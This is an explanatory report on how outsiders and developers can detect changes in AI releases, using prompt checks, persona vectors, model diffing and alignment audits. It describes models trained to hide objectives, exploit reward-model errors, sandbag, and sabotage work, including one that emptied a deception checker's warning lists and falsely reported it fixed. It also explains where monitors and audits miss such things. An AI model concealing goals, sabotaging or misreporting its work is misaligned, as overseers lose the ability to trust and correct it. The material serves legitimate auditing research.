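Companies differ in how much of the deployment layer they disclose. xAI's files on GitHub show changes line by line, and Willison (2025) traced one correction to three added words, "even when asked". Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. The ChatGPT prompts that Willison compared in April 2025 were leaked copies.

Even an accurate copy of the provider's prompt covers only part of what reaches the model. Businesses that build on the model write their own instructions, which they may want to keep from competitors. Providers can also change filters and routing rules without editing the prompt. Some apps add reminders mid-conversation. Anthropic's published prompts have listed several of these by name, including one for long conversations, without giving their full text. Apps with a memory feature also give the model notes from earlier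 chats, so the input differs for every user. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that memory had in some cases made the flattery worse, so two people with the same published prompt could have seen noticeably different behavior from ChatGPT.

The main rules that mention system prompts do not require developers to publish them. Under a US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", companies that sell language models to federal agencies should disclose ideological judgements built into the models. They can comply by disclosing the system prompt, or by providing specifications, evaluations or other documents instead. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from the same month, developers of the most capable models should include the system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, and the report goes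 to the regulator rather than the public.

### Checking that a disclosed prompt is in use

A company could publish one prompt and use another. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025), in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*, developed a statistical test that can help to detect this. They designed it for people who suspect that a rival has copied their prompt, but the same steps work for a disclosed one:

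1. The tester runs the model with the known prompt, sends it a set of questions and collects several answers to each.
2. The tester sends the same questions to the service under suspicion.
3. A small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. The tester averages the lists for each source and measures how similar the two averages are.
4. The tester compares this similarity with the values that random shuffling produces, as in the "serendipity" example. An unusually low similarity suggests that the two sources differ.

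Levin and colleagues found that the test can detect even small changes in a prompt's wording from their effect on the answers. That sensitivity is a problem for anyone checking a public chatbot, because the test relies on both sources using the same model with the same settings. A filter, a memory, a search tool or new weights could all produce a mismatch even if the company is using exactly the prompt it published.

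A match is also hard to interpret, because the test may have too little data to detect a difference. A tester can estimate the test's sensitivity by adding a sentence to the known prompt and checking how many answers it takes to detect the addition. The test can still miss instructions that matter only for certain subjects. A hidden line about South Africa might not change answers about cookery or tax returns, so the questions have to include the subjects on which a company might want to influence the answers.

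### Why an unchanged prompt settles little

A prompt that passes such a test doesn't show whether the weights have changed. A company criticised for a published instruction could delete it and train the same tendency into the model. The answers might hardly change. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the "loving" character raised a model's kindness score almost as much when it was in the prompt as when it was in the weights. The published prompt would look more neutral, but the tendency would now be in the weights, where outsiders cannot read it.

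A prompt can also hide a tendency that remains in the weights. In July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4, when asked "What do you think?", reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and then searched for what Musk or xAI had said. As Willison documents, xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that required answers to come from "independent analysis". This may well have stopped the searches in the app. But the published fix changed only the prompt, so a business that gave Grok 4 a search tool and its own instructions could still have seen the same behavior. A tester with API access could check by turning on search and asking for the model's opinion on a disputed subject, once with xAI's added line and once without it.

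## Reading the change inside the model

When a system prompt hides a tendency, the tendency is still in the weights, and someone who has the weights can look for it without waiting for the model to act on it. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each list has about 4,000 numbers. Many traits seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. When the model flatters someone, its activations lie further along the flattery direction than when it is candid.

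### Finding the direction of a trait

To compare an old and a new release for flattery, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Instruct the old model to flatter, then to be candid, and collect its answers to the same questions both times. Discard answers that ignored the instruction.
2. Average the activations at one layer over the flattering answers, which gives m₊, and over the candid answers, which gives m₋.
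3. Subtract one average from the other and divide by the length of the result. This gives a direction of length 1: d = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖.
4. Run both releases on the same neutral prompts and average each one's activations, which gives h_old and h_new. Project both averages onto the direction. The shift is h_new · d − h_old · d.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers. If the flattering answers average (5, 2) and the candid ones average (2, −2), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). If the old release averages (4, 1) on neutral prompts, its reading is 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8, or 3.2. If the new release averages (2, 0) on the same prompts, its reading is 1.2, so it has moved by 2 towards candour, which is 40% of the distance between the flattering and the candid answers.

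A new release at (8, −2) would have moved more than twice as far from the old one, but its reading would still be 3.2, because the move is at right angles to d. A reading detects changes only along the directions someone chose to measure.

### Following a model through training

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version of this procedure. Given the name and description of a trait, a program writes the contrasting prompts and extracts the direction, which Anthropic calls a persona vector. The main tests covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic trained the models on data that altered their character. Even training on wrong answers to mathematics problems increased all three traits.

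The directions also helped predict such changes before training. Anthropic estimated how far each conversation in a large public collection would push a model along a direction, then trained models on the highest-scoring conversations, the lowest-scoring ones, or a random selection. The highest-scoring conversations produced more of the trait than the random ones, and the lowest-scoring ones usually produced less. The method still worked after a language model removed the conversations that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining conversations were requests for romantic role-play, which pushed the model towards sycophancy.

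System prompts also change the readings. When Anthropic wrote prompts that encouraged a trait to varying degrees, the reading rose before the model began its answer. A changed reading is therefore evidence of a change in the weights only if both releases ran with the same prompt.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably such readings detect harmful training. They found directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful and harmless data and took readings on 115 neutral prompts every ten training steps. They also measured the share of misaligned answers at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model to predict this share from the shifts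 along these seven directions.

They tested the resulting monitor on 468 checkpoints from three datasets that they had not used for fitting. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 met this threshold. The monitor missed 4 of these (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor that used only a persona vector for evil missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones.

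The choice of directions mattered a lot. Seven style directions, such as warmth, formality and verbosity, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, not much better than seven random directions, which missed 43.9%. Measuring a model's tone is therefore a poor way to tell whether its behavior has become harmful.

Harmless training also shifts the readings. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe advice about the same questions. In Llama, the safe advice moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, so the two would have been hard to tell apart by the size of the shift alone. But the pattern across the seven traits was different, and the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment for the safe advice. It could tell the two apart because it had learned from examples of both kinds of training.

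Of 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before the answers crossed the threshold in only 4. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a check that takes little compute and can help decide when to run fuller tests. Internal readings are more valuable when ordinary tests miss the change. In Kaplan's 75% version of Qwen, for example, the internal readings had changed but the answers with reasoning on had not.

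The low error rates apply to models and training much like those used to fit the monitors. A monitor fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Refitting it on the larger model's data reduced the share it missed to 16.4%. The monitors also missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints when the training adjusted all the weights instead of a small added set. They failed on models that were misaligned from the start, and refitting did not solve this. A commercial release usually involves far more training than any of these experiments.

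Internal readings need a null test as much as the model's answers do. Kaplan trained two copies of a model on the same data with different random seeds, and on some traits their readings differed by about 20% of the full effect of harmful training. Choosing different test prompts moved the readings by only 1 to 3%. Error bars that reflect only the choice of prompts would therefore make a difference between two training runs look much more certain than it is.

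### How firmly a model stays in character

A release can also differ from its predecessor in how easily it slips out of its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They subtracted the average over all roles from the model's activations when it answered as its ordinary self. The result is the assistant axis, and a high reading on it means the model is acting as the usual Assistant.

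This axis roughly matches the direction along which the characters vary most. Lu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and found that it was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Pushing a model's activations along the axis changed how it described itself. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they also pushed it away from the Assistant end, it claimed it was born in São Paulo. Pushing models towards the Assistant end made them give fewer harmful answers when prompted to play a villain. The axis therefore affects conduct as well as manner, which fits the view that both belong to one character.

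The models also drifted along the axis without intervention from the researchers. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user was distressed or pressed them about their own nature. When one user became convinced that Qwen was awakening, Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". A test with one question per conversation would miss a difference between releases that appears only after several turns. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, so a fair comparison would send both releases the same messages.

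The researchers tested whether position predicts behavior by giving the models a role and an innocuous question, measuring their position, and then asking for something harmful. Models further from the Assistant end complied more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has moved towards. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

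Lu and colleagues also provide causal evidence. They wrote a program that adds the direction only when the reading falls below a typical Assistant level, and only enough to restore that level. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. (Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.) None of the three models was a frontier model or reasoned before answering, so the axis may be less useful for the assistants most people use now.

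### Whether a direction means what its name says

The subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets of answers. If the flattering answers are also longer and full of exclamation marks, the "flattery" direction will partly measure length and punctuation. A new release that writes shorter answers could then seem less flattering even if it still approves every bad plan.

Steering helps to check whether a direction in the model's activations affects its conduct or mostly tracks its manner. The tester adds some of the direction to the activations while the model answers questions about flawed business plans. The direction affects conduct if the model starts to approve plans that leave out staff costs, but mostly tracks manner if the model only adds compliments. Anthropic ran checks of this kind and found that models steered towards sycophancy flattered the user.

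Steering shows that a direction can produce a trait, but a new release may have changed in some other way. Reversing the change is a stronger test. When Anthropic subtracted the corresponding directions from models that had gained unwanted traits in training, the traits weakened, but the models also became less capable. A tester could shift the new release along the direction until its reading matches the old one's, then see whether the flattery returns.

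Some traits are hard to check by steering. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted directions for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100. In Qwen, steering raised the scores for general traits, such as sarcasm and sycophancy, by an average of 21 points. It raised the scores for nine traits related to agent work, such as resourcefulness and ethical conduct, by an average of under 4 points.

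This is partly because both models already scored at least 70 on all nine agent traits, which left less room for the scores to rise. Steering away from the traits would have been more informative, but Zeng and colleagues only steered towards them. They also asked the model what it would do, for example when a teammate stops work close to a deadline, rather than having it carry out the task. These results therefore don't show whether such directions can reveal a change in how a release behaves as an agent.

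Sometimes the procedure cannot begin because the model refuses the instructions. gpt-oss-20b would not produce evil answers when the instructions contained the word "evil", so the subtraction could not be done. Zeng and colleagues instead took the direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model, and it worked in the original. Testers will need this workaround more often as new releases get better at refusing.

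A direction from the old model may also fit the new one badly. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four traits from saved states of the open model OLMo-3 7B. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, although directions extracted after 0.22% of pre-training could still steer the finished chat model.

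With a similarity of 0.3, a shift of 10 units along the model's current direction measures only 3 units along the old one, so an old direction can pass the steering check and still greatly understate a change. Most of the movement happened early in pre-training, so two neighbouring releases built on the same base model should agree much better. A tester can check this by extracting the direction from each release and comparing the two. If the releases have activation lists of different lengths, as models with different designs often do, the tester cannot apply the old direction to the new model without some kind of translation.

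### Searching for changes without naming a trait

All these readings require the tester to name a trait first. Sparse autoencoders allow a more open search. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers or a language model label each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. One feature may respond to legal language and another to line breaks.

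Researchers can compare two versions of a model by running both on the same text and looking for features whose average activity has changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this for successive checkpoints, using one fixed dictionary of features. It also checks whether each feature responds to formatting, such as section breaks, or to the content of the problem, which helps separate changes in presentation from changes in substance. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2025 comparison of an emergently misaligned model with the model it came from. In that comparison, the feature that differed most represented a toxic persona.

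Comparing individual features can reveal changes that an overall comparison misses. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that a model's activations as a whole stayed closely aligned with the original's even after substantial fine-tuning, while some features flipped.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models with different designs by building a dictionary that covers two models and reserves some features for each. When they compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, without telling the program to look for politics, one of the features found only in Qwen represented agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one of those found only in Llama represented American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, and adjusting the Qwen feature increased or decreased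 censorship on sensitive Chinese topics.

The same dictionary could also translate a persona vector from one model to the other. Once translated, a sycophancy direction from Llama made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. None of the dictionary's 131,072 features matched that direction closely; the best had a cosine similarity of 0.38. A tester who looked for a single feature labelled "sycophancy" might find none and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

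Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that this kind of search might have flagged the flattering GPT-4o update before its release, which is plausible but untested. On artificial data with known differences, their method found more of the real differences than the standard design did, but it generally also reported more false ones. Each candidate difference therefore needs a steering check and a behavioral test.

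### Comparing the next word

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs less access to the model, because it uses only the scores the model gives to every possible next token. The method is based on the idea that training on a subject slightly raises the scores of related words in all contexts. A model fine-tuned on texts about baking may give "cake" a higher score than before, even in a news article.

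The simplest version takes the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web pages, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, it subtracts the old model's score for every token from the new model's and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. The most frequent tokens are a clue to what the training was about.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given 52 unusual biases and then trained to conceal them. One was the belief that automatic graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another bias. The program surfaced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases.

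This is impressive for a method that asks the model no questions, but the researchers already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to them. An investigator who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out that the model adds it to recipes. The results also depend on the choice of text, as a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. A release that flatters less may also leave no telltale word, because flattery isn't tied to a particular subject.

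### When reading the answers is enough

These methods take effort, so it matters how much they add to reading the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of searching for differences in answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple one, a language model notes how each pair of answers differs, and the program groups and summarises the notes. In the other, a separate model reads the answers, and a sparse autoencoder finds the features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

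On 500 new prompts, the two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate and interesting, and applied about equally often. The simple method's descriptions were easier to use. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the simple method identified tables, while the feature-based method identified vertical bars and hyphens. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. For a model trained on risky financial advice, only the simple method detected that the answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

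The study is good evidence that features add little to the analysis of finished answers. However, its features came from the separate reader, and neither method looked inside the models under comparison. The result therefore doesn't count against persona vectors or crosscoders, which can in principle detect a tendency before it appears in a model's behaviour.

In Kempf and colleagues' third comparison, both methods missed that one model had learned to assume its user was a woman, just as Google DeepMind's agent had missed it in a model trained the same way. The model never stated the assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to its internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

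For most questions about a new release, it makes sense to start with the model's answers, which are easy to compare and show the behavior users will see. Internal methods are worth the extra effort when there is a specific reason to think the answers hide something, such as a reasoning phase or a known trigger.

### Who can take the readings

Outsiders can use trait directions and features only on models whose weights are public. Diff Mining needs next-token scores from both versions, which must split text into the same tokens. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, outsiders can examine only its answers unless the developer gives them more access or publishes its own internal measurements. Developers do use these methods. During Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, for instance, Anthropic compared internal features to track signs that the model recognised tests.

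A developer can choose which readings to publish. Seven traits at 30 layers give 210 readings, and about ten of them would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance if nothing had changed. The developer could publish the most flattering one without stating anything false. Fixing the traits, the layer and the prompts in advance prevents this. Kaplan, for instance, chose the layer for each model before measuring. It also helps to publish the same readings for a version that received harmless training, along with the results of steering.

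Internal measures can also become less reliable when a developer trains a model against them. Before relying on a measure to test the finished model, outsiders should therefore ask whether the developer used it during training.

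## Audits tried on models with planted tendencies

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has unwanted tendencies or goals. Auditors may question the model, search its training data or inspect its activations, and nobody tells them in advance what to look for. If an audit of a new release finds no problems, either the model has none or the auditors missed them. An audit's hit rate is the share of a model's real problems that it finds. Nobody can calculate this rate for an ordinary release, because nobody knows what the model's real problems are.

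Researchers plant a tendency in a model, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The researchers call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

### The auditing game of 2025

The best-known trial dates from 2025, when Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective concerned reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers planted it as follows:

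1. They trained the model on made-up documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, which described 52 systematic errors that reward models supposedly make. In this fiction, a study from Oxford had found that reward models overrate recipes containing chocolate and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors and left out the other five.
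3. They also trained it to conceal the objective, even under hostile questioning.

The five omitted errors helped to show whether the model had learned 47 separate habits or one general tendency. It began to exploit those five as well, along with new errors that it read about in the prompt. After reading an article about reward models' preference for code blocks, for instance, it put a pointless one in an answer about solar panels. It followed the preferences of reward models more than those of other groups, such as mathematicians. The planted tendency was therefore close to a disposition, since it appeared in situations that the training had not covered.

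After a period of free exploration, each team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to the exploitation of reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors.

| Team | Access | Found the objective | Working hours until the key discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
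| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | API only | No | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Teams 1 to 3 succeeded by finding the made-up documents, which were one in 10,000 of the pre-training texts they received. On Team 1, a single researcher found them by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the sparse-autoencoder features that became active. One of these features responded to text about reward models' errors. Team 2 first listed the model's oddities and then looked for features connected with them. Tags that the organisers had left in the data by mistake also helped.

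Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answers so that the model seemed to be continuing its private notes. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. A made-up name that kept recurring in the documents led the team to them slightly sooner than those terms did.

Marks and colleagues later found that team 1 had not needed to look inside the model, so the team's speed doesn't by itself show the value of doing so. They used a small separate language model to search the training data for texts similar in meaning to team 1's sentence, and one of the made-up documents ranked 20th. Using the features worked in some cases where this search failed, such as when the starting point was a recipe with chocolate in it. The researchers concluded that tools for looking inside a model can help in principle,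 but that more blind trials are needed to show that they help in practice.

Team 4 was made up of researchers outside Anthropic, with access like that of most outsiders. It noticed some clues, such as the model giving itself an average of 8.5 when asked to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10. But the team never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours. Without the training data, it could not rule out the simpler explanation that training had rewarded each oddity directly. The team could have found the answer through the API by asking the model about the Oxford study, which could have produced a description of the study and a list of all 52 errors, but it did not know there was a study to ask about.

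Team 3 is the most useful comparison for team 4 because both teams only sent prompts and read answers, even though team 3 had the weights. Team 3 also had the training data, which team 4 lacked. For outsiders, searching the training data may therefore be more useful than having the weights. This advantage was probably larger in the game than it would be elsewhere, since ordinary training data may contain no explicit statement of a model's objective. Four teams of different sizes are also too few to rank the methods with any confidence.

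Some of the methods did not work on a second model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. This is the model with a preference for chocolate on which Kocher and colleagues later tried Diff Mining. When researchers had the original model complete a text describing "the assistant" from outside, 11.4% of continuations revealed something about the errors. In the replica, the rate was close to zero after training against confessions. One internal feature was still active whenever the replica exploited an error, but nobody ran a game with human teams, so it is unclear whether auditors would have understood the feature.

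With the add-on from *Introspection Adapters*, which trains models to describe their own behaviour, the replica reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. The replica never mentioned the objective behind them. A list of behaviours is still useful for telling whether a release has changed, but less useful for predicting what the model will do next.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

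An auditing game with human teams is hard to repeat, because the auditors know the answer afterwards. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) used an AI agent as the auditor, and the agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models.

Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training used examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stricter version also penalised confessions. This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).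 Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against confessions and on about 2% after the stricter version.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In each audit it investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

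| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three unusual ways of prompting, operated by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
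| Summaries from Petri, a program that tests models in simulated conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use the same prompting methods as the three that made no difference. The best ones helped because a second model produced a large variety of prompts and showed the agent all the results.

The agent's success rate differed greatly between models, which the overall averages don't show. When the researchers planted the behaviour with documents and used the milder training against confessions, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on average across tools, and 86.6% with the best tool. When they used conversations and the stricter training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Someone promoting an auditing tool could therefore truthfully report either a success rate of 87% or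 almost no benefit, depending on which models they chose.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can yield good clues without helping the agent. There were several reasons for this:

- The agent often left a tool unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, it never tried it.
- Misleading output drew it away from better lines of inquiry. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those. With Petri's summaries available, it questioned the model itself only about a third as often.
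- It misread the evidence. One model had a planted tendency to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described exactly this, but the agent took it for sycophancy.

Sometimes a tool did help. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse-autoencoder features, several of which concerned regulation. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably make better use of such clues. Until someone tests this, showing that a tool produces relevant clues is weak evidence that an audit using it would find the problem.

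The higher the hit rate, the more reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose one release in ten has a hidden tendency of this kind and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of such tendencies, a clean result lowers the chance that the release has one from 10% to 0.042/(0.042 + 0.9), or 4.5%. If it finds only 22%, the chance falls to 8%. These figures are generous because they assume no false alarms. AuditBench cannot measure the false-alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have planted tendencies and the agent must submit ten guesses whatever it finds.

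Researchers also need to check that the models actually show their planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. When an auditor misses a behaviour, the reason may be that the model seldom shows it.

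Newer tools have done only slightly better. *Introspection Adapters* reports that the agent succeeded 59% of the time with its add-on and 53% with the next-best tool, but the current version of AuditBench gives 58.0% for plain-text continuation with a helper. The add-on also gave weak evidence of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, in two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had used in a game about it. Ten other methods had failed to identify these models reliably. The add-on produced self-reports of sandbagging in 33% of the two models' responses, compared with 15.8% for models with other planted faults.

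### Three saboteurs and a misleading average

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit Anthropic runs on new Claude models before release. They used five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about the company's internal code. They had trained three of them to sabotage work done for Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, while mostly behaving normally elsewhere. One saboteur had learned from examples of drastic sabotage and the other two mainly from subtler ones. The remaining two variants were benign.

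Anthropic's internal version of Petri, an automated agent, generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, using the same settings as a real audit. It scored and summarised the transcripts and wrote an overall report on each model. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

Bowman classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. Coin tosses would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average. The transcripts are better evidence than this score, because Bowman found open sabotage by all three saboteurs. In one transcript, a model had to repair a crashing program that checked AI outputs for signs of deception. The model emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was fixed.

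On its own, the agent exposed only the drastic saboteur. It nearly always flagged the other two models' sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the overall reports left this out, and the two models' average scores were no higher than the benign models' scores.

An average can hide such evidence. Suppose the agent scores 2,000 transcripts per model from 1 to 10, and a benign model averages 2. A saboteur behaves identically except in ten transcripts, where it scores 9 instead of 2. Its average rises by 10 × 7/2,000, or 0.035. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference between two such averages is 1.5 × √(2/2,000), or about 0.047, so the rise could easily be chance. But anyone who sorts the transcripts by score will see the ten bad ones at once. Bowman did much the same and found many of the incriminating transcripts among those the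 agent had scored highly for bizarre behaviour.

The results also depended on which models were compared. Even the benign variants misbehaved more than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released, apparently as a side effect of their extra training. If the benign variants had behaved as well as the released model, the averages alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. A rise in the average can therefore show that something has changed between two releases, but an unchanged average does not rule out a rare but serious tendency.

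A chart of average misbehaviour scores in a release document is more informative about a rare tendency if the developer also gives the number of transcripts above a serious threshold, describes the worst ones and says whether a person read them. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a score means nothing in absolute terms because it depends on an arbitrary mix of hostile prompts, so comparing two releases requires testing both on the same mix. Anthropic gives a similar caution about its estimates of how often ordinary models show particular failures. Its researchers had often refined the test scenarios against specific models, so another model's lower rate may only mean that nobody had found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

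The trial was an easy test in several ways. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors or to recognise audits, and Bowman knew that some of the models might be saboteurs. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditors more chances to catch them. A model whose only sabotage was to work slightly below its ability, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, would have been much harder to catch. No single transcript would prove sabotage, so the auditors would need to compare averages, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

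Some evidence suggests that full audits of real releases also miss misbehaviour. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The group noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected that the assessment had missed more.

### Planted and natural tendencies

These hit rates may not apply to ordinary releases, because planted tendencies may not closely resemble those that arise in ordinary training. Planting usually involves a short burst of training on a single subject, which can leave the kind of traces that Diff Mining is designed to detect.

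In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran open models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an agent look for unexpected answers and edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

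The researchers then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped auditors find planted tendencies. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but when the researchers checked one of them, its output stated the link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. A concept that is out of place in the conversation can reveal a planted tendency, but the causes of the natural behaviours were already in the prompt, so they did not stand out.

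This result is a serious warning about internal tools, though the two kinds of test have different goals. The task in AuditBench is to identify a model's tendency, whereas Karvonen and colleagues asked what causes one particular answer. A tool that fails to explain a single error about random numbers could still help reveal that a release has become more flattering.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each set of models, they adjusted the training until the quirk appeared about equally often. Auditing tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. It was often hardest to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original post-training, which is closer to how a natural tendency would arise.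 They also trained new models to imitate the answers of the first ones. A tool that answers questions about a model's activations identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the imitators.

These results suggest that hit rates on planted tendencies are too optimistic, but planting can also make an audit harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that planting a tendency often damages a model's ordinary abilities. Some models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reasons when asked to explain themselves, so auditors lost an obvious source of clues. Across 19 of the small models with harmless quirks, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

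The pattern was less regular in medical models that Wang and colleagues had trained to show biases. For racial bias, the tool's output was more relevant in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). For gender bias, it was less relevant in models that had kept more of their ability to chat (correlation −0.40). There is therefore no standard amount by which to lower a hit rate on planted tendencies to estimate the rate for real releases.

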